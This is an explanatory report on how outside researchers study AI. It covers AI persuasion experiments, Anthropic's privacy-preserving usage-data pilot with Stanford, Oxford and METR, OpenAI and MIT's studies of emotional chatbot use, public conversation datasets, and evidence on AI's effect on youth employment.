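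In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a position on one of ten UK policy issues, from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, and rated their agreement again. Software randomly assigned each participant to talk with a person arguing for the position, an AI arguing for it, or an AI chatting about something neutral. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

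The human persuaders came from five groups:

- ordinary people;
- winners of an online persuasion tournament;
- debaters who had competed at world championships;
- debaters of the same standard who had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said;
- professional canvassers from a British fundraising company.

AI beat all five. In the first two studies, it moved people's views by about 14 points more than the neutral conversation did. The debaters' effect was six points smaller than AI's, and coaching reduced the gap only to four. The canvassers' effect was also about six points smaller, though most of them had held thousands of such conversations.

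When the researchers then slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters', its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, which suggests that the AI had been more persuasive mainly because it supplied more information. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

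In the fourth study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 7 pence and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence. But when participants were contacted again in September, the AI's effect on political views had dropped from 13 points to 2, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

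This was a good question for outsiders. They could use models that anyone can buy, and they compared four companies' products without having one of their own to defend. A developer would have had conflicting interests in the result, since a persuasive model appeals to marketers but worries regulators. The institute also had experience from earlier experiments. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes three, with more than 76,000 participants and 19 models.

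The study can't show how much AI changes opinion in daily life, because the participants were paid volunteers and few people will spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's arguments about policy without pay. Researchers would need the companies' records to learn how often chatbots try to persuade people in ordinary use. Outside research isn't always open either. The institute withheld nearly all the transcripts because they often contained personal details and could help someone train a more persuasive model.

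### What universities and worker organisations add

An ethics committee at Oxford and a review board at the institute approved the persuasion study. Access to such review is one of the main things universities offer. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Interviewees from industry and nonprofits said having no formal ethics review made it harder to study people, especially when the research was risky. A manager at one nonprofit dealt with this by paying for student fellowships at universities, which the manager also considered more neutral.

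Universities also have people trained in interviews, fieldwork and experiments. Usage data might show that thousands of people talk to a chatbot about loneliness, but someone has to ask them whether they then see more or less of their friends. Researchers in every discipline told Bo and colleagues that they valued this kind of work more than they practised it, and they preferred studies in real settings to laboratory studies.

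Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money and then difficulty finding participants. One interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people work with AI after losing a grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. A third had to recruit several times because scammers posed as qualified participants. Ethics approval also caused delays, but the survey respondents rated it a fairly minor problem. Some younger researchers had supervisors who discouraged them from working with human subjects.

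Of the 17 interviewees, 14 worked at universities and only one in industry, so the view that universities are more neutral came largely from people who work in them. But several interviewees also criticized their own field, saying that existing experiments on how people use AI were badly designed or didn't answer the intended question.

Unions and civil society groups can use their contact with people affected by AI to do their own research. In September 2025, the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), a union of workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, published a study of Americans who do data work for AI, such as labelling examples for models to learn from. They surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15. According to Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), the study found that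 the poor conditions already known from the Global South also exist in the United States.

Developers left data labour out of 92% of their release reports. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to say which annotation services they used, so SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, mapped their suppliers from press reports, union statements and company publications. Workers can also help to design the research. Members of an African content moderators' union co-wrote *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (Malgwi, Mathenge and colleagues, 2025), which used a questionnaire answered by 81 people.

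Surveys of 160 or 81 people can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. Unions also have their own aims, and Malgwi and colleagues say they fitted their questionnaire to the unions' organising goals. The developers could settle many factual questions by naming their contractors and publishing what they pay.

### Are outsiders too slow?

The usual objection to outside research is that outside researchers are slow and test old models, and there is good evidence that they do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models. Where possible, it used an Epoch AI index of AI ability to compare each paper's models with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The typical paper was 10.5 points behind, more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about four points a year.

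The true lag may be smaller. Most papers don't give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated them. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the gap was only 3.5 points.

Publication then adds more delay. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, checked 40 studies and found that the newest model in a typical journal article was 395 days old when the article appeared. In preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, it was 56 days old. Iacono picked the studies by hand, so they may not be representative, but the figures suggest that journal publication causes much of the delay.

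How quickly a study of AI goes out of date depends on the question. A paper reporting that AI can't diagnose a disease may be wrong about current models by the time it is published. The finding that AI can out-argue champion debaters is more likely to stay true, because newer models are unlikely to be worse at debating. Iacono argues that findings about trust, learning and how people work often last longer than test scores, although nobody has yet measured how much longer. Many people also use free or older models, so a study of last year's model may describe their experience quite well.

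Developers can also be slow to publish results. Reuel and colleagues found that OpenAI published its fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model.

The reply is therefore strongest for questions about what the newest models can do, where developers have a head start, and much weaker for questions about how AI affects people, which take anyone time to answer. Outsiders could reduce the delay by posting preprints and repeating their most important tests on a current model before publication, which only three of Iacono's 40 studies clearly did. They could also make more careful claims. About half of the abstracts that Gringras and Salahshoor checked drew conclusions about "AI" in general from tests of particular models. Earlier access to models is harder for outsiders to arrange because it depends on the companies' consent or on laws that protect testers and compel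 companies to share data.

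## How can outside researchers study the way people use a company's AI?

Outside researchers can ask a company to answer their questions using its usage data, do a joint study with the company, or gather conversations and survey answers without its help. Companies can offer by far the largest samples, but they decide which customers a study includes and what the researchers see. Many chatbot conversations are also too private to hand over. The fullest attempt to get around this privacy problem is Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio.

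### How Anthropic Insights works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how a company can use AI to summarise conversations so that no person has to read them. Anthropic adapted the process for outside researchers in 2026. It has five steps:

1. The researcher writes a fixed set of questions to ask about every conversation. A question can be open ("what task is the user working on?"), multiple-choice or numeric.
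2. Anthropic draws a sample of conversations, and Claude answers the questions for each one, with instructions to leave out private details.
3. Software turns each answer to an open question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers. It simply counts the answers to the other questions.
4. The software drops any group that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
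5. Claude writes a title and short description for each remaining group, and a further automatic check removes groups whose descriptions contain private information.

The researcher sees the title and description of each group and the number of conversations in it. One group in the 2024 paper, for example, contained conversations from people working on traffic flow and transport systems. The researcher can't read the conversations themselves.

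Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. But the accuracy test covered only the topics of conversations. In its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic warned researchers not to cite the 94% figure to support findings about how Claude behaved or how users felt.

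### How a badly worded question misleads

If a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will give one even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. Anthropic's example is a question about each user's attitude to running. Claude might label someone who asked for book recommendations as disliking running, because people read sitting down. If only 1,000 of 250,000 conversations mentioned exercise, the results would still give an attitude to running for all 250,000.

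This is a bigger problem when researchers are looking for harm. If they ask what Claude did wrong and don't allow the answer "nothing", every ordinary conversation adds to the count of failures. The instructions for naming groups make this worse by slightly favouring titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic found that a correct answer given without hedging could be grouped under "overconfidence", and ordinary legal guidance under "uncredentialed legal advice".

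Anthropic advises researchers to include an "n/a" option, or to pick out the relevant conversations first and group only those. It also advises against using the size of open-ended groups to measure how common something is, because Claude may describe the same behaviour in several ways, splitting it between groups, and two runs on the same data produce different groups. About 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, cover more than one topic, but each goes into a single group.

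A researcher who had the transcripts could find the mistake about running by reading a dozen of them. With Anthropic Insights, nobody can compare the results with the transcripts, and outside researchers get only the finished groups. Anthropic's own staff can at least reword a question many times over several weeks, and they sometimes have other records to check against. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the product's own records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions Claude had labelled as creating or changing code.

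### The 2026 pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR

Anthropic began working with three outside groups in February 2026: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. It chose them because they had expertise its own team lacked. It already had relationships with all three and trusted them to tolerate the flaws of a pilot.

Each partner proposed its own research questions. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped put these into a form the tool could handle and checked the proposals for legal risk, but says it didn't steer the partners towards flattering results. The partners then tried out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations themselves. They could make final changes before Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the questions.

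Anthropic then ran each study on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and paid for the runs. Stanford and Oxford studied conversations on Claude.ai, while METR studied Claude Code. METR's sample came from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train models on their data. It included conversations from before and after a model release so that METR could compare use in the two periods.

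The pilot is a poor guide to how organisations use AI because all the conversations came from people on Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic excluded its business customers, including companies that build their own products on Claude. An analyst who used Claude through a bank's account would not be in the data, though one who used a personal account for the same work might be.

The trial runs revealed only some of the problems. People use WildChat more than Claude for casual and creative purposes, so questions that had worked well on WildChat sometimes produced misleading groups on the real data. Anthropic deleted all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made the descriptions misleading.

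Anthropic staff also read every group description before sharing it. They shared most evidence of people misusing Claude, but altered or removed descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, and told the partners why. The table shows how much of the open-ended data these changes affected. Oxford's figures leave out the deleted question.

| Partner | Product studied | Groups altered or removed | Share of conversations affected |
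|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The partners had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a draft. Anthropic had the right to review the drafts for user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. It asked the partners to correct some of their descriptions of the tool. It also published the grouped results the partners had received, so that other researchers could analyse them.

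### What the partners found

The Stanford researchers found that in more than half of conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep this kind of work for themselves. People were most likely to give Claude such tasks when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. Claude decided which tasks counted as consequential, so the "more than half" figure depends on a judgement the researchers couldn't check.

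In Oxford's early results, people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and pushed back more where it refused or disagreed. These are correlations, and Claude may be warmer towards people who are already cheerful. The results also rely on Claude to judge people's emotions, and Tamkin and colleagues hadn't tested that kind of judgement.

METR is trying to measure how much time coding agents save. It had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, then compared this with the time the task actually took. Anthropic reported that newer models appeared to save users significantly more time than older ones, and that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of software developers. A correlation doesn't establish the size of the saving, because if Claude's estimates were all double the true times, they would still correlate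 perfectly, but the speedup would look twice as large. The comparison between models is more reliable because the same error would affect both, but people may also use newer models for different tasks.

When Anthropic announced these results in August, Stanford had published its write-up, and Oxford and METR were still working on theirs.

### The privacy audit

Before releasing the data, Anthropic gave it to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users or otherwise breach Anthropic's privacy rules for the project. It couldn't identify anyone, but it linked one group to a popular open-source software project because the group's description had kept some of the software project's distinctive wording. Anthropic didn't count this as a breach, since many unrelated people used the software, but it plans to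 raise the minimum group size substantially.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from invented medical chats on a local copy of the system. Their paper, *CLIOPATRA*, argues that the audit didn't rule out such an attack. Anthropic considers the attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile.

Larger groups would protect users better but make the tool less useful for studying rare behaviour. A few hundred people with an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot could be grouped with a much larger number who had asked it for advice about relationships, and go unnoticed.

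### How independent was the pilot?

The partners could choose their own questions and reach their own conclusions. Their agreements explicitly allowed them to publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic's privacy rules also classify unflattering findings as research results, so it would be hard for the company to suppress one on privacy grounds. One example in the rules is a finding that many people ask Claude how to cheat on their romantic partners.

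The partners had much less independence over the data. Anthropic drew the samples, ran the tool and had the final say on what to share. Its Societal Impacts team made that decision, which is probably better than leaving it to lawyers or publicists, but the team's members are still Anthropic employees. They held back descriptions of ways around the company's safeguards. There are good reasons not to publish such material, but it is also the material that could embarrass a company most. Anthropic could have let an outside reviewer read the deleted descriptions in confidence, as it let METR read the private version of its risk report.

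Anthropic chose partners it already knew, which made the pilot easier to run but limits what the pilot can prove. A critic Anthropic didn't know might have asked more awkward questions or argued harder over a deletion. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology to serve the public, complains that researchers need insider contacts even to ask for this kind of access. It also warns that researchers may hesitate to publish unflattering results if their work depends on a company's goodwill. There is no sign that this happened in the pilot, but all three groups would presumably like to use the data again.

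The Center would prefer a shared system through which researchers could put the same question to several companies. The model for this is the US drug regulator's Sentinel System, where health records stay with hospitals and insurers and researchers receive only the answers to their queries. Strauss and colleagues' *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (AI Disclosures Project, 2025) proposed different levels of access: limited samples for researchers, broader query access for approved auditors, and more detail for regulators. Anthropic found that its pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time. For now, it is inviting researchers to register their interest while it decides whether it can expand the programme.

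### OpenAI and MIT's study of emotional use

Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study, so its partners couldn't follow the same person from one month to the next. The Center for Humane Technology argues that some of the most important patterns only appear over many conversations. It points to the case of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at sixteen. According to the court filings, he first used ChatGPT for homework, and over several months it became a confidant. (The Center advised his family's lawyers.)

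OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed people over time in two connected studies. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports OpenAI's analysis of its own platform and summarises a randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes the trial in full.

For the platform analysis, OpenAI wrote 25 automatic tests for signs of emotion, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling someone by a pet name. A language model applied the tests to more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. OpenAI focused on people who spoke to ChatGPT through its Advanced Voice Mode. It compared a random sample of these users with the heaviest users, those among the top 1,000 by usage on at least one day. It also surveyed users, receiving 4,076 replies, and followed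 about 6,000 of the heavy users for three months.

Even among heavy users, most conversations contained few signs of emotion. But a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations, which an average for all users would have hidden. A few users became more emotional over the three months, and a few became less so. OpenAI couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else in their lives caused these changes.

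OpenAI and MIT ran the trial to get better evidence about causes. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it. Participants used a ChatGPT account created for the trial for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and received $100. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, each pairing one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. An ethics board approved the trial, and the researchers registered their main questions in advance.

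By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. For the same amount of use, people with either voice did a little better than people who typed. The regression coefficient for the engaging voice was −0.11 on emotional dependence, which the researchers measured from 1 to 5. These advantages faded with longer use. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

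In the trial, people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more. This matched what OpenAI had seen on its platform, but it doesn't establish that heavy use does harm, because participants chose how much extra time to spend with the chatbot and lonely people may have chosen more. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day and the maximum was under 28 minutes, so the trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. More than 60% of the people recruited are missing from the results, and the averages could be misleading if those who dropped out had reacted differently to the chatbot.

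### Was Anthropic's pilot the first of its kind?

Anthropic said it believed the pilot was the first time outside researchers had "run public independent studies on an AI company's own usage data". The most obvious possible exception is OpenAI's work with MIT, but the MIT researchers weren't independently studying ordinary customers. They contributed to the platform paper, but OpenAI designed and ran the analysis of its users' conversations. MIT led the paper on the trial, though four of that paper's authors were OpenAI employees, and the conversations came from volunteers with special accounts. The MIT researchers did have better evidence than Anthropic's partners in one important way, because they could connect what people did with what they said about their lives.

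Other academics had worked with usage data before the pilot. In The Context Window's *I read the AI usage reports*, an academic dean who helped write OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* says that no AI lab has ever paid him. Being unpaid makes a co-author more independent, but the paper was still OpenAI's. Economists at MIT and Boston University studied how demand shifts between AI models, using a dataset they built from the records of OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests on to many models but isn't a developer itself.

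Anthropic's claim therefore seems right if it refers to outsiders choosing their own questions about a leading developer's customers and publishing their own conclusions, but other outsiders had already worked with an AI company's usage data.

### Research without a company's permission

Researchers who don't want to depend on a company often start with WildChat. Its creators offered people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish their conversations. The original release has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Anyone who doubts a finding based on WildChat can read the conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses 100,000 of the English ones, leaving out explicit and adversarial conversations.

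WildChat's main weaknesses are that it is old and that its users are probably not typical. They sought out a free chatbot and agreed to publish what they typed, and Tamkin and colleagues found that many of them wanted prompts for image generators. A newer version includes more recent models and has 3.2 million conversations, after its creators removed 1.54 million toxic ones. But it is very repetitive. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with about a million of its English conversations, and a filter for repeated phrases removed three quarters of them.

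Many chatbots also let people share a conversation through a public link. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 of these conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, which lets researchers compare companies. But people share conversations they find funny, useful or shocking, and have little reason to share dull or very private ones.

Anka Reuel, who led the study of developers' release reports, and Shayne Longpre lead the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing datasets to try to get more from them. It covers 24,521 conversations with 52 models. Reuel told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that there was "no independent source to corroborate" what companies publish about how people use AI.

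The team tested how much a company's choice of data matters by applying the filter that Anthropic uses to select work-related conversations for its Economic Index. According to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), the filter would have removed 48% of the Observatory's conversations. Sexual content appeared in 16.7% of the removed conversations, compared with 2.4% in Anthropic's analysis, and harassment and hate appeared in 27.5%, compared with 5.66%. A study of work has good reason to leave out such material, but readers may take its results as a picture of everything people do with AI. The Observatory's own sample is small, and people may not contribute their most sensitive conversations.

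Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat histories. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) draws on more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 Americans, who were paid for their ChatGPT and Gemini histories from July to October 2025. Histories like these show how a person's use changes over months, and researchers can ask the donors about their lives. Recent donations from Claude users would also be better than WildChat for testing questions meant for Anthropic Insights, because researchers could check the answers against the kind of conversations they planned to study.

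Donors still choose whether to take part, and their files may lack important details. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) began with 553 donated conversations from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. Only 145 remained after the researchers removed short exchanges and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity. The files didn't record how users had set up their companions, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the app from the effect of the character created on it.

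Web traffic data are broader but less detailed. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* counts visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites but does not cover what they typed. The Pew Research Center (2025) studied the recorded browsing of a panel and found that 13% had visited an AI tool's website during a month, while 58% had made a search that produced an AI summary. If Pew had only asked people whether they used AI, many might have forgotten the summaries or not known that AI wrote them.

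Surveys are better for finding out why people use a chatbot, whether they trust it, and whether they feel lonelier. They can also reach people who never use AI. But the answers depend on memory and honesty, and some people will be embarrassed to admit that they consider a chatbot a friend.

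## What can usage data say about jobs?

Usage data can show which tasks people give to AI and how closely they supervise it, but not whether their employers then hire fewer people. Employment is a useful test of how company data and outside data fit together, because each contains only part of the evidence.

### How the companies sort AI use

For the Anthropic Economic Index, Claude matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and the work they involve. Anthropic then links the task to the occupation it usually belongs to. If a bakery owner asks Claude to look for errors in a contract, the conversation might count as paralegal work.

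The Index also separates automation from augmentation. A conversation counts as automation when the user leaves the task to Claude with little or no input, as in "translate this document", or only sends the result back for changes. It counts as augmentation when the user works through the task with Claude. In January 2026, Anthropic added five basic measures: how complex the task is, how much skill it takes, whether it is for work, education or personal use, how much autonomy Claude has, and whether Claude succeeds.

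Earlier editions of the Index each covered a single week. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously and recorded what they produced. About 93% of conversations in Claude's chat service and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, produced an output that Claude could identify. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

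People left much more of the work to Claude in some products than in others. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt. Researchers who only counted tasks would treat the two as the same work, although the person did far more of it in chat or Cowork.

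In highly paid kinds of work, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in low-paid work, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic suggested that if people stay involved in the most valuable tasks, AI looks more like a help to workers than a replacement. That may be true of the person in the conversation, but a manager who spends an hour on a market analysis with Claude may be doing work that a junior analyst did last year.

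The June edition also linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to records of how they used Claude. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. People who automated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects, but Anthropic couldn't rule out that enthusiasts are more willing to hand over whole tasks. The sample excluded anyone with fewer than five recent sessions, so it would have missed people who lost a job in the spring and stopped using Claude.

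The survey revealed a weakness in sorting people's work by task. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of Claude sessions. Managers presumably use Claude mostly for tasks outside management, which the Index counts under other occupations.

OpenAI's Signals series sorts messages by topic and by what the user wants, not by occupation. Requests to get something done are the closest thing it has to a measure of automation, but a request for a business letter could come from a secretary saving time or from a manager who no longer has a secretary. The October update also leaves out business accounts and Codex, where employers would be more likely to automate work on a large scale.

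Google drew a more definite conclusion from its usage data. As Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, Google's July study, ATLAS, found that AI was helping workers, not replacing them, and major news outlets repeated this in their headlines. But like Signals, ATLAS omits coding agents and products for businesses. It includes some requests sent by companies' own software, but researchers can't tell from these who, if anyone, used to do the work.

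### Why this doesn't measure job loss

People who lose work to AI are mostly missing from usage data, and the colleagues who stay can make AI's effect on jobs look better than it is. If a publisher replaces six of its ten translators with an automated service, the four who remain may use a chatbot more than before, and their conversations will look like AI helping people to translate.

Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time before leaving in May, had pushed the company to share its usage data. But when policymakers approached her at an AI summit in India in February, she had to explain that a worker's conversations with ChatGPT showed only part of AI's effect on jobs. She told Tiku that usage data won't show whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker. The worker's client would make that decision and might choose another developer's agent, so the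 worker's own chats wouldn't reveal it in advance.

Anthropic similarly concedes in the June edition that it can't conclusively identify the jobs of people who use Claude, and that Claude's economic impact will be visible in employment and productivity figures as much as in usage logs.

Even a perfect record of what AI does in every job wouldn't be enough to determine its effect on employment, which also depends on how much customers buy. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), describes how AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates but can also increase demand for workers by making them more productive.

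A simple example shows how much the number of jobs depends on demand. A company has 100 workers who each make 10 units a month, or 1,000 in total. If AI doubles each worker's output to 20 units, the company needs one worker for every 20 units it can sell each month.

| Units customers buy | Workers needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | −50 |
| 1,500 | 75 | −25 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0 |
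| 2,500 | 125 | +25 |

Employment grows only if sales more than double. Whether they do depends partly on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. If wages are the company's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, the price halves. With a constant elasticity *e*, halving the price multiplies sales by 2<sup>*e*</sup>. Sales of 1,500 units correspond to an elasticity of about 0.58, and sales of 2,500 to about 1.32. An elasticity of 1 would leave employment unchanged. Many small businesses might buy a custom website at half the current price, but cheaper accountants would barely change the number of tax returns people file.

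The mix of uses in the developer's logs could be much the same whether the company ended up with 75 workers or 125. In both cases, drafting might make up 40% of AI use, checking 35% and looking things up 25%. The company would probably send more messages with 125 workers. But the number of messages also rises when existing staff get used to a tool, or when the developer releases a better one, so it is a poor guide to how many people have jobs.

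The company's payroll wouldn't be enough either. If the company grew to 125 workers by taking customers from a rival, the rival might have lost as many workers as the company gained. Economists therefore need records from many employers, including some that don't use AI.

### What payroll and hiring records show

The best-known outside evidence comes from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any given month. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how susceptible an occupation's tasks are to automation by a language model. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three.

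Between November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there were about 89 in the first and 110 in the second by the end. Since 89 is 19% less than 110, the researchers reported a gap of 19%. The gap is larger than the 11% fall because it compares employment in the more exposed occupations with what it would have been if they had grown as fast as the less exposed ones.

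Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms rose by about 6%. Young people were getting fewer of the exposed jobs mainly because firms were hiring fewer of them, not because firms were losing more of their existing young staff.

The Stanford team doesn't claim that AI caused the gap. In one version of the analysis, young people's employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the difference fell to 9 points once the team accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation. When it also accounted for interest rates and remote work, the difference was 8 points and no longer statistically significant.

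This doesn't rule out an effect from AI. If language models are best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, AI would hurt young graduates most, and adjusting for education would hide some of the effect. But exposed and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT's release, particularly during the pandemic. Fortune (2026) reported that critics, including economists at Google, had objected as soon as the first version of the study appeared in August 2025.

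The gap has since widened from 15% to 19%, long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the team excludes technology firms. This makes interest rates and problems specific to the technology industry less likely explanations. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their work, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) warned that the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring had become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. They plan to update the main figures every month.

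In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied hiring in France using administrative records of people starting and leaving permanent jobs from January 2019 to March 2026. A language model scored each occupation on how much of its work AI could do, given the expertise, physical presence and human contact the work required. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* lists translators, interpreters and journalists among the most exposed.

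Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reported that the gap was smaller in older age groups.

The number of permanent contracts ending among the same young people also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. When hiring and departures fall together, the number of people in work may barely change. Consistent with this, the Banque de France says total employment at firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. But a first job can still be harder to find, because fewer workers are leaving positions that newcomers could fill.

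The hiring figures cover only permanent contracts, so they would miss a switch to temporary staff. The exposure scores describe what AI could do in an occupation, which may be quite different from what employers use it for. An economic slowdown that hit office work hardest could produce a similar pattern, because firms would hire less and employees would be more reluctant to resign.

Statistics Canada reached a more reassuring conclusion, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The agency used labour force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 from January 2006 to August 2026, and compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. For workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI, from 4% to 3.3%, than in jobs where AI was more likely to substitute for people, where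 it fell from 3.2% to 3%.

Coding jobs looked worse, with the hiring rate falling from 2.5% to 1.9%. But Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, said the rate had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and that firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. He also said it was hard to separate the effects of AI from those of US tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth.

A survey can easily miss a change in a small group. With hiring rates near 3%, only a few dozen of every thousand young people surveyed will be new hires, and far fewer in any one occupation. The Bank of Canada also found little sign of a large effect on the labour market, but its *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* reports some signs that certain people are finding it harder to get work in the occupations most exposed to AI.

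### Why the studies differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers counted different things. The Stanford team counted people in jobs, the French team counted new permanent contracts, and Statistics Canada calculated new hires as a share of employment. A hiring rate can hold steady while a group of workers shrinks. A 3% hiring rate means 30 new hires in a workforce of 1,000, but 24 in a workforce of 800.

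Age probably matters too. In the Stanford analysis that found an 18-point difference for workers aged 22 to 25, the difference for those aged 26 to 30 was only about 5 points and not statistically significant. Statistics Canada grouped both ages with teenagers, which could hide a problem that mainly affects recent graduates. The French group, aged 21 to 29, was also broader than Stanford's, yet it had a large gap in hiring. This may be because hiring reacts faster than total employment, which includes everyone who already had a job.

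Different data sources could explain part of the contrast between the United States and Canada. The gap is larger in the ADP records than in US national surveys. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and people in exposed occupations, whereas Statistics Canada used a national survey. A Canadian payroll study might find results closer to Stanford's.

The countries' economies also differed over these years, and the researchers defined exposure differently. Statistics Canada tried to distinguish jobs where AI can replace people from jobs where it mainly helps them. Stanford's main comparison used a general measure of what language models can do, and the team examined that distinction separately.

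The results of the three studies conflict less than the headlines suggest. None found large job losses across the economy. In both France and the United States, the evidence suggests that employers are hiring fewer young people but not dismissing more of those they already employ. The evidence on how much AI has contributed to this is much weaker.

### Joining usage data to employment records

The Stanford team used the Anthropic Economic Index to study the difference between AI replacing workers and helping them. The team compared Anthropic's estimates of how people use Claude for each occupation's tasks with ADP's employment figures. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew more slowly in occupations where people used Claude more to automate tasks. An increase of one standard deviation in automation was associated with about 10 percentage points less growth, after controlling for how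 much people used Claude overall and as a collaborator.

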